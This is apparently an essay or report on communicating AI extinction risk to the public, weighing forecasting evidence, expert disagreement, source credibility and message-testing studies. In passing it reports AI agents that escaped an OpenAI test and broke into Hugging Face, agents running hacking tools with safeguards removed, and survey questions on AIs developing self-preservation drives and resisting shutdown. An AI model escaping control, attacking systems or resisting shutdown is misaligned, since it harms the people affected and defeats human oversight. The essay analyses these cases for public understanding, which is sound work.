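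The way a chart is drawn can also affect how well people predict exponential growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021), 122 volunteers saw graphs of the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30. They did better with a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up multiplies the number by the same amount, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. On that scale, their estimates were about right when cases grew by 31% a day, but too low when growth was faster.

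For example, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. The table starts from 100 units and compares continued doubling with a straight-line guess that adds 100 units every nine months.

| Months from the start | Doubling every nine months | Adding the same amount every nine months |
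|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 200 | 200 |
| 18 | 400 | 300 |
| 27 | 800 | 400 |
| 36 | 1,600 | 500 |

Suppose one forecast has a quantity doubling every nine months and another has it growing in a straight line. After nine months both give twice the starting amount, so the early growth gives no reason to prefer either. After three years, the doubling forecast gives 16 times the starting amount and the straight-line forecast gives five times. If the doubling continues, a person who reasons in straight lines will be too low by a factor of more than three, and will probably find the doubling forecast wild.

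But the forecast is right only if the doubling continues. Epoch AI also estimates that quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023. Two more years at that rate would have brought a 36-fold increase, while growth at the later rate would have brought about a sixfold one. Growth shows signs of slowing further since 2024, though they are not statistically significant. If the doubling time stretched to 18 months, computing power would grow only fourfold in three years, less than the straight-line guess. More computing power also does not translate directly into more ability.

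Exponential growth bias is a good explanation for why people underestimate what a trend implies if it lasts, but it doesn't show whether the trend will last. In experiments on the bias, researchers decide in advance that a curve will continue and grade people against it, which nobody can do for AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the bias makes scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a widely read story of rapid recursive self-improvement, feel unrealistic to the public. That is plausible, but they infer it from research on other subjects, not from an experiment with AI forecasts. Readers might also find *AI 2027* unrealistic because they doubt its assumptions.

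### Echoes of hype and science fiction

People who can't check a claim judge it by how similar claims turned out, which counts against claims about AI. Hamel and Zanini recall that in 2023 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that AI could automate 60 to 70% of the work people do. The estimate was about technical feasibility, but it is easy to mistake for a prediction that most jobs will disappear. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by only 0.3 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI, compared with 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. A worker who heard such a warning and then saw nothing happen has some reason to discount the next one.

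Extinction sounds even more familiar, because people have seen it in films. Trippenbach and colleagues think that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* give audiences a picture of losing control of machines, but also lead them to group the idea with killer robots and superheroes. The Minnesota truck driver who mentioned *The Terminator* to a reporter was, like most of us, comparing an unfamiliar danger to something he knew. People also tend to avoid thinking about their own deaths, which gives them another reason to treat extinction as fiction.

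Dario Amodei of Anthropic conceded in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some people warning about AI risk had used language that sounded like religion or science fiction. Listeners who already suspect marketing take such language as confirmation that the claims have no solid basis.

Insiders can also mistake dislike for disbelief. In December 2025, the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman quoted an OpenAI researcher, who posts as Roon, as being delighted to have a "computer friend that never takes the day off". Goldman observed that many people would find such a friend threatening. They may be worried about rent or a data centre planned near their home, and she called their scepticism a rational response to the stakes.

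### Failed forecasts in both directions

Critics have a simpler explanation for the gap: insiders have expected too much of AI for decades, and everyone else has noticed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews past predictions of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Analysts of such predictions have found that forecasters tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, although the analysts had few predictions to work from. A predicted date that keeps moving back as time passes is weak evidence about AI.

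Forecasts of AI use have also been too optimistic. Hamel and Zanini cite a survey by the bank UBS in which 84% of firms expected to be using AI in production at scale within twelve months. A year later, in March 2026, 19% were.

Insiders answer that recent forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too cautious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In the first, forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022, but it scored about 50%. Forecasters underestimated progress again in 2023, and AI experts underestimated it by even more.

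The Riemann proof is a more striking case. In a 2025 survey described in the review of AGI forecasting, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81%, and another quarter at 30%. Spread evenly over fifteen years, those estimates imply about a 10% chance each year for the optimists and a little over 2% for the pessimists. The proof came in 2026. One event can't prove a probability wrong, but this one came surprisingly early even for the optimists.

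Expert forecasts of AGI moved the same way. In 2022 the median researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. An insider will see experts catching up with events. A sceptic can answer that if a forecast moves thirteen years in one year, it was never very reliable. According to the review, experts' answers also change substantially with the wording of the question.

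The record suggests trusting insiders more about what models will soon do than about how quickly the rest of the world will change in response. Even on abilities, test scores need some discounting, because companies can aim their training at a well-known benchmark. Hamel and Zanini report that Karpathy, who joined Anthropic in May 2026, wrote at the end of 2025 that he had lost trust in benchmarks. Such targeted training is a less likely explanation for the Riemann proof, since there was no answer to train on.

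### AI as a normal technology

The most developed alternative to the insiders' view comes from two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They see AI as a tool whose effects people shape, and they reject the habit of treating it as a separate species. A "normal" technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They use the phrase to describe today's AI, to make a prediction about the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat AI.

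Their prediction depends on separating the stages of AI progress. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then use it to build products, such as a code editor. Early users try the products, and only later do people and organisations adapt to them. Invention can move fast while the later stages stay slow, because firms have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. On this view, AI's effects will unfold over decades, and existing institutions will have time to keep control. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan describes a large gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

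The evidence on adoption so far fits their account well. Besides the UBS figures, Hamel and Zanini cite a 2025 survey of 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 89% said AI had made no difference to their firms' productivity over three years. Both surveys were finished before the big advances of autumn 2026, but firms take longer than a few months to reorganise.

Insiders mostly accept that AI's effects have been gradual but dispute what this implies. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that a technology can arrive gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike anything before it. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argues that if AI advances as far as he expects, nobody will be able to treat it as a normal technology.

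A better reply from insiders is that AI research may not have to wait for slow adoption. The companies that build the models are also their first users, so they can put a new agent to work on the next model without waiting for a hospital or an insurance company to change its procedures. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up is evidence that this has begun. How far it can go is still unclear, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and chip factories take longer to build than software. But frontier models could improve very quickly while adoption elsewhere stayed slow for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence would look much the same.

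### Newport and the closed circle

Critics also explain how so many insiders could make the same mistake. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take a job building it, and more likely to stay. The review of AGI forecasting warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field for this reason. People who join the field then spend their days, and often their evenings, with colleagues who share the assumption. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic according to Fortune (2026), wrote in September that senior employees were generally the most worried. That could be because they know the most, or because people who believe most strongly in Anthropic's mission are the ones who rise there.

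Marks, like Evan Hubinger, was writing in support of Jacob Coxon. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, answered them both the next day in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He blames a "technological salvation ideology", a phrase he borrows from the writer Adam Becker. He thinks many people at OpenAI and Anthropic see themselves as prophets of a machine that will either heal the world or destroy it.

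Newport's technical argument is more interesting than his diagnosis. He describes an agent as an ordinary program that keeps asking a language model what to do next and then does it. Millions of programmers use such agents with little trouble. He argues that the dangerous ones, such as those that attacked Hugging Face in July, combined four unusual features:

- They had hacking tools.
- Their language model had lost its usual safeguards against dangerous requests.
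- The program carried out nearly anything the model suggested.
- They ran for long periods, sometimes days, without supervision.

Companies could stop building agents like that, he says, and lose almost no revenue.

In a second essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport turns to superintelligence, which Hubinger had said he feared. He argues that nobody knows how to build such a system, that larger language models won't be enough, and that several major inventions are missing. The companies answer that AI will make those inventions itself. Newport considers this a new version of a story that futurists have told since the 1960s, and a way to avoid the technical details. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

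Insiders can answer the charge that they are a closed circle by naming people the companies don't employ who share their concern, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano. They can also cite the July petition, which about 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. But the signatories all work inside the circle, so their number is evidence of their sincerity and little else. Christiano is hardly an outsider either, since he sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Hinton is a better witness because he made his reputation long before the current companies existed, but he is only one person.

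Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Even if Newport is right about the culture of AI companies, their staff could still be right about AI. Likewise, insiders who attribute every doubt to exponential growth bias have not shown that the doubts are wrong.

The evidence since September on Newport's claim about missing inventions is mixed. The Riemann proof is evidence against his remark that language models are more limited than company press releases suggest, at least in mathematics. But people still came up with the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, as Newport would expect. AI research is also harder to automate than proof, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing an idea for a better model requires training and evaluating one, which takes time and a lot of computing power.

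### What the evidence has settled

AI can do long pieces of expert work in fields where a computer can check the answers. Denying this was reasonable in 2024 but is mistaken now. Sceptics have been right that businesses would be slow to change. There is also less disagreement about today's systems than the September exchange suggests. Hubinger rates the risk from current models as low, and Newport agrees that agents with hacking tools can do serious harm.

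The size of AI's recent gains is partly settled. Hamel and Zanini object that METR's sixteen-hour figure overstates AI's abilities because agents do worse on messy real-world tasks, METR counts a 50% success rate, and the engineers hired to set the human times were slow. METR's own staff did the same tasks 5 to 18 times faster. These are fair criticisms of the number, but they matter less to the trend. If the figure were ten times too high, it would be off by a little over three doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach sixteen hours just under two years later.

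By the same arithmetic, other fields, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, are about three to four years behind software, if they improve at the same rate, which nobody has established. Hamel and Zanini doubt that they do, because so much of the recent progress depends on answers that a computer can check. They also calculate that an agent with a 1% chance of error at each step has about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without one. Such errors are a serious problem when they go unnoticed, but when a test catches one, the agent can try again, which is another reason coding has pulled ahead.

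It is unclear whether the trend will continue. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, to METR's data. They estimated that the fastest growth had already passed by February 2026, though they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make their own forecast. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic, which is evidence against a slowdown, but that finding covers only one company's models and uses a different measure. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence. It argues that a forecast date means little unless the target is precisely defined and the measurements are comparable over time.

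Some of these questions will become clearer within a few years, and each side could say in advance what would change its mind. Insiders would have a stronger case if time horizons began to double as quickly in other fields as they do in software, or if researchers began crediting AI with the central ideas behind new models. Sceptics would have a stronger case if the gains stayed confined to work that a computer can check. The danger from superintelligence will remain a matter of judgement for longer, because no such system exists to examine.

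## Choosing who speaks

Few people can check for themselves whether an AI could escape human control, so most have to decide whom to believe. Experts are the obvious speakers, but listeners accept an expert's word only if they think the expert is honest as well as knowledgeable. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI are employed by companies that sell it, so listeners may doubt their honesty.

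### Expertise and trustworthiness

Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy a listener thinks a speaker is. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan treats both qualities as necessary, but a speaker can have one without the other. A tobacco company's chemist may know more about cigarettes than most doctors, but smokers have good reason to doubt what the chemist says.

Hovland and Weiss (1951) reported the classic experiment in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale history students articles on four current topics, each with a source named at the end. One article was about whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, and others saw the same text attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered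 trustworthy. The students had given their opinions on these topics five days earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey.

Hovland and Weiss measured persuasion as the share of cases in which a student moved towards an article's position, minus the share in which a student moved away. The net change was 23% under trusted names and 6.6% under distrusted ones. Yet both groups learned about the same amount, answering 84% and 81.5% of questions correctly on a quiz about the facts. Students understood the articles attributed to *Pravda* but didn't believe them. A clearer explanation does little for listeners who already understand a message but distrust its source.

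The effect also depended on the topic. On submarines, Oppenheimer's name produced a net change of 36% and *Pravda*'s produced none. On whether television would close cinemas, a film-gossip columnist whom about a fifth of the class trusted did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Each group had only about 30 readers, so the difference may be chance, or the students may have thought a gossip columnist knew the film business.

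Four weeks later, the trusted names had lost their advantage. Agreement had fallen among students who saw a trusted name and risen among those who saw a distrusted one, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14%, respectively. Psychologists call the delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought people remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. They did not expect this when a speaker is so closely tied to a position that people think of the two together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is probably tied to AI in that way.

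The main analysis covered only 61 students. Every article had a name on it, so the experiment can't show whether trusted names help or distrusted names do harm. Hovland and Weiss suspected it was mostly harm. If they were right, a communicator gains more by avoiding a speaker the audience distrusts than by finding a famous one it admires.

### Telling people that experts agree

A speaker can also appeal to the agreement of a whole field. Climate campaigners often point out that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. According to the gateway belief model, the theory behind this message, people who learn how many scientists agree become more likely to believe in human-caused climate change, then worry about it more, and then support public action more.

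Most early tests of the idea were American. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) describes a much wider one, with 10,527 participants, who underestimated the scientific agreement by an average of 12 percentage points before reading anything. The researchers measured the message's effects in standard deviations, written *d*. The last column below converts each effect into the chance that a random person who read the message gives a higher answer than a random person who didn't, assuming answers follow a bell curve. A message with no effect would give 50%.

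| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | Chance of a higher answer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief in climate change and its human cause | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52 to 53% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | About 50% |

The message that climate scientists agree taught people what scientists think but barely changed people's own views. Telling them that 88% of the experts surveyed also call climate change a crisis had no further effect. But the basic message is a single sentence that is easy to repeat, and it worked better on people who distrusted climate scientists and on people with right-leaning views, because they had underestimated the agreement by more.

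Researchers still disagree about how much this matters. In some experiments, consensus messages made people feel pushed and so more resistant, which psychologists call reactance. Earlier studies of American conservatives found anything from a stronger effect than average to a backfire, though the 27-country test found no sign that the message polarises people. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how group loyalties affect beliefs about science, doubts that such results carry over to ordinary life, where people hear rival messages and agreeing with one side can show which group they belong to.

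*New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025), written for a general audience, describes an experiment that supporters of the model can cite. Brief exposure to climate misinformation lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, and lower estimates went with weaker belief and less support for action. The model seems to hold when perceived agreement falls as well as when it rises. But this was also an experiment with brief exposure, so it doesn't answer Kahan's objection.

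People may also learn that experts agree without seeing why that should count. In *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus Can Help to Correct False Beliefs*, van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021) studied more than 1,500 American adults who held false beliefs. They taught participants why a scientific consensus is valuable and how to recognise one, then showed them a news article about a consensus that contradicted their beliefs. For genetically engineered food, this worked better than reporting the consensus alone. It may not work for climate change, which suggests that climate doubters have some other reason for discounting the scientists.

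### When a non-expert is right to defer

It is one thing for people to defer to experts and another for them to be right to do so. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use:

- the arguments that each expert gives, including how well each answers the other
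- how many other experts agree with each one
- credentials and other experts' opinions of them
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Novices usually can't judge expert arguments directly, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first expert knows more, though he warns that a well-coached speaker can look better informed than they are.

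Counting experts looks safer, but the count can mislead. Let $H$ be a disputed claim, and let $X(H)$ mean that expert X believes it. When a listener learns that X believes $H$, the odds on $H$ should change by a factor of

$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \text{not } H)}$$

This is how likely X would be to believe the claim if it were true, divided by how likely X would be to believe it if it were false. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the odds should change by a further factor of

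$$\frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H), H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H), \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and each expert has an 80% chance of believing it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Learning that one expert believes it multiplies the odds by four, the ratio of 80% to 20%, which raises the chance to about 31%. A second expert who reaches the same view independently raises it to 64%. But if other experts simply copy the first, the chance stays at 31%, even if a thousand of them do so.

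If one expert learns a claim from another, looks hard for flaws in the reasons for it and finds none, their agreement is additional evidence because they might have found a flaw. Goldman thinks a novice can often expect scientists to criticise one another in this way.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's argument for that conclusion. The argument relies on the principle that agreement adds no evidence when people's opinions aren't independent. Coady thinks this principle is not true in general and that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to sympathise with him is that people often choose whom to follow. If a thousand competent people chose the same leader from those available, their choice is some evidence about that leader, even if they now repeat everything the leader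 says.

Goldman illustrates the influence of interests with a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The researchers may all have been sincere, since an interest can distort a person's judgement without making them lie. Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, which is harder for outsiders to detect.

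Track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because claims that only an expert can judge today may become easy to judge later. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can check the prediction on the day. Someone who has repeatedly predicted eclipses correctly probably knows something about the subject, and a novice can recognise this without learning any astronomy.

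### Why AI is harder than climate change

Climate science does well on most of these checks. Scientists in many countries have reached the same conclusion from separate kinds of data, and thermometers now record the warming they predicted. AI risk does much worse, because experts disagree about it, it is unclear which experts are relevant, and many of them own shares in AI companies.

Expert estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for research on neural networks, has put it below 1%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the reasons for such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received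 111 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. At most about ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field was also working.

Respondents rated each statement from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
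|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

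The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, much like other software, and tended to think that the risks are overstated and that people can always turn AI off. Others saw future AI as an agent that may resist control. The percentages in the table imply that at least a fifth of the respondents thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that people generally overstate the risk. These opinions are compatible, but a speaker could quote either one as "what experts think".

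Field suspects that many sceptics have never encountered the arguments. About 63% of respondents had heard little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself, because it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

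The connection may run the other way, though, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The correlations were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence explained only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought the risks overstated. Field partly tested the theory by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short passages, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. A short passage can teach only so much, and only 87 people got that far in the survey, but the result gives little support to the hope that explaining the arguments would bring experts together. Field published the study before the Hugging Face break-in and the proofs of 2026, and some of those experts may since have changed their minds.

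There is also no profession whose job is to know whether AI will kill everyone. Machine learning researchers understand how models learn, but a takeover would also depend on computer security, biology, economics and how governments respond. In Field's survey, the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, and most of the others knew little about safety theory. Each side can therefore say the other lacks the right expertise. A novice cannot settle this, because the experts also disagree about which expertise matters.

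By Goldman's reasoning, the 1,400 signatures on the July petition are much weaker evidence than 1,400 independent judgements, because the signatories work at the same few companies. They are still stronger evidence than a single judgement, because many signatories have seen unreleased models and had reason to look for mistakes in the argument. Their record of forecasting AI progress is a reason to trust them about the next model, but nobody has a similar record of predicting extinction.

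An honest message about agreement among AI experts therefore has to be modest. A speaker can say that three-quarters of the researchers in one small survey thought their field should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the climate experiments are a guide, hearing this will teach an audience something about expert opinion but have little effect on how worried they are. Listeners are likely to answer a stronger claim by pointing to LeCun's disagreement. Admitting that experts disagree may make the message slightly less persuasive, but it doesn't seem to damage the speaker's credibility.

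### Whom people trust on AI

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 86% wanted the law to make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Most people seem to want someone other than the companies to check that AI is safe.

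Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) provides the fullest evidence on whom the public trusts to speak about AI safety. It reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, people most often chose AI researchers at universities. International bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists also did well, but one in five respondents trusted nobody.

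Distrust was more common among some of the people a speaker might most want to reach. Among those who had never used AI, 35% trusted nobody on the subject. The figure was 29% for both conservatives and people in rural areas. People who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects weren't more trusting either, and 30% of them trusted no one. A professor may be the best available speaker for the country as a whole and still fail to win the trust of a roomful of worried people.

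The pollsters also scored people on how much they knew about what AI can already do. Low scorers trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers, and they were the most willing to let technology companies decide how to develop advanced AI. High scorers trusted university researchers most, though 26% of them trusted nobody. Some of the questions were about whether AI can deceive people or act to avoid being shut down, so the score partly measured whether people had heard the case for worrying.

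Most people don't get their information about AI from the people they trust most. Their main sources were social media, traditional news and science communicators. University researchers usually reach the public through someone else's channel, so the audience has to trust the channel as well as the researcher.

### What happened when researchers changed the messenger

Surveys show whom people say they trust, but someone who says they trust professors may still ignore one. Testing whether people listen to a speaker requires showing them a message from that speaker and seeing what changes.

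The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about existential risks, ran two early studies. Its *Paper Summary* describes the first, which showed news articles and videos to 500 Americans and Dutch people, with 50 people for each item. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after reading or watching. The average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no control group, and participants could guess why they were being asked again, so some of the rise may have come from people giving the expected answer.

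In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven more items to 350 Americans and asked whether they trusted the outlet. It measured how many people ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction afterwards, or mentioned it for the first time. The figure was 52% for *The Economist* and 48% for CNN, CNBC and one of two articles in *Time*. More than 80% of participants had some trust in those outlets. The figure was about 30% for two items from Fox News, which just under 60% trusted. Several of the more successful items featured well-known people or university professors, and the organisation concluded that a leading AI professor on a trusted outlet works best.

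That may be right, but the evidence is weak. With 50 people per item, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. The Fox video raised the average estimate of extinction risk about as much as the *Economist* article did, and the Fox article and the second *Time* article raised it least. The items also differed in length, format and argument. One of the Fox items showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, so its message differed as well as its messenger. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's first summary also pointed out that Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, attracts educated and liberal people, 74% of whom had voted for Joe Biden.

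The research firm Engagious ran dial tests of messages with small groups of American conservatives and liberals in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Participants turned a dial while listening to show how they felt about each passage, then took part in a discussion. Engagious reports the findings in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

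The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious removed the three men and told the story of the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test and broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, what they had considered conjecture in July now seemed real, and the warnings no longer sounded like scaremongering.

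Engagious concluded that people need an example of actual harm before catastrophic risk seems plausible. Its test can't quite establish that, because the second script differed in other ways too. It included an acknowledgement that the subject sounds like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't think applied to them, with one that AI is dehumanising. Each round also had different participants, and the published summary doesn't give their number or scores. The first script may also have failed because of the three men it relied on. Engagious didn't try a university researcher, or a former employee with nothing to sell.

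Still, the change makes sense given Goldman's distinction. Only experts can judge a chief executive's forecast, so other listeners have to trust the executive. Once investigators have confirmed a break-in, listeners can judge it as they would any other news. The July groups also supported all six safety measures that Engagious proposed, whether or not they feared catastrophe, so people who won't believe Altman may already agree with much of what a speaker wants to ask for.

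The messenger made almost no difference in the best-controlled experiment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read nothing or one of four short texts. The texts described AI's effect on the environment as either good or bad and attributed this to either scientists or the news. Participants then rated the effect they expected AI to have on the environment, from -100 to 100.

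| Text | Source: scientists | Source: news |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI is bad for the environment | -28.4 | -30.4 |

The figures are changes relative to people who read nothing. The content of the text mattered a great deal, while its source made very little difference. Among the many other outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, the source clearly affected only one, whether people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it.

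The reasonable reading of this result is that swapping one respectable, anonymous source for another does little, while a source that the audience actively distrusts can still ruin a good argument. The two versions of each text were almost identical, with one crediting "a recent scientific study" and the other "a recent news article". Neither source had a name, a face or an obvious motive, and the news articles were themselves reporting scientists' work. Hovland and Weiss, by contrast, compared Oppenheimer with *Pravda*. An Oxford master's dissertation, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, also suggests that being believed matters. Its study of 1,200 Americans found that the credibility of the message and the fear it caused were the main influences on how risky people thought AI was.

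### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about danger in order to sell AI. In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* set out the commercial logic that if AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, only a few companies can build it safely, and investors should fund them. Amodei argues that it is responsible to build the most powerful AI with strong safeguards before less careful competitors do, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive who co-hosts a podcast on communication, described the warnings as "part fundraising" and part justification for the companies' existence, with perhaps a little ego.

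The warnings create risks for the companies that make them, which is a better reply than the usual one, that no sensible company would frighten its own customers. A message that puts off the public may still attract investors and large business customers. Axios reported that several chief executives were privately nervous about a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election, and that talk of doom could lead voters to demand regulation. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told the same reporter that some executives see the warnings as genuine concern.

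Both explanations can be true of the same person. Somebody who sincerely believes that AI is dangerous may find that saying so helps raise money, which may make the belief easier to keep. The cancer drug studies suggest that sincerity doesn't make a belief correct. The suspicion also applies outside the companies, since a safety nonprofit depends on donors who are worried about AI, and a professor who predicts disaster may sell more books than one who doesn't.

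Listeners are right to give more weight to a statement when the speaker stands to lose something by making it. A chief executive who is raising money has a reason to call AI immensely powerful whether or not it is, so by Goldman's fraction the claim should barely change anyone's mind. Someone who will lose money or friends by giving a warning probably believes it. Jacob Coxon, who gave up equity when he left Anthropic, is a better witness in this respect than the company's press office. Such a loss is stronger evidence that the speaker is sincere than that the warning is correct.

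What a speaker asks for also matters. Saying "AI is dangerous, so careful companies like ours should build it" serves the company, while saying "AI is dangerous, so make us slow down" usually doesn't. The employees' petition was closer to the second. Sceptics can fairly object that some strict rules, such as expensive licences, would also protect today's leading companies from new competitors, but a slowdown that applied to those companies would deny them the growth their investors are paying for.

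An AI company employee who speaks to a sceptical audience can mention their salary and shares before anybody asks, and say which of their claims would be good for the share price. They can also talk mainly about what they have seen at work, and leave the question of how likely extinction is to someone without a stake, ideally speaking alongside an informed sceptic. If the audience distrusts the whole industry, it may be better to send somebody else and give that person the facts.

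## Choosing which risks to raise, and how much fear to use

A speaker who fears that AI could kill everyone can still open with near-term harms, those already happening or expected soon. These are easier to picture, such as a lost job, a scam call or a chatbot that harms a child. The speaker may care about both kinds of danger, but a short interview leaves room for only one opening, and listeners may remember little else.

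Two groups with very different beliefs recommend opening with near-term harms. The first thinks talk of extinction is mistaken. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how society assesses catastrophic risks, quotes the editorial and disputes it. The second group is very worried about extinction, but thinks the public is more likely to act on concerns about jobs or children, and hopes the resulting laws will reduce both kinds of danger. Experiments on messages can test the second group's tactics, but can't show whether the first group is right about AI.

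### The message test that put extinction last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a November 2025 paper by Trippenbach and colleagues, makes the fullest case for those tactics. Part of the case is an online test on 20 and 21 October 2025, in which 1,063 Americans judged 18 short messages. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

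The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. On average, each person saw each message a little over three times. A message chosen as best about as often as worst scores around zero. Forcing a choice avoids a common problem with ratings, where people give high marks to everything.

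Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied least from one wording to another. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it did worst "across all demographics".

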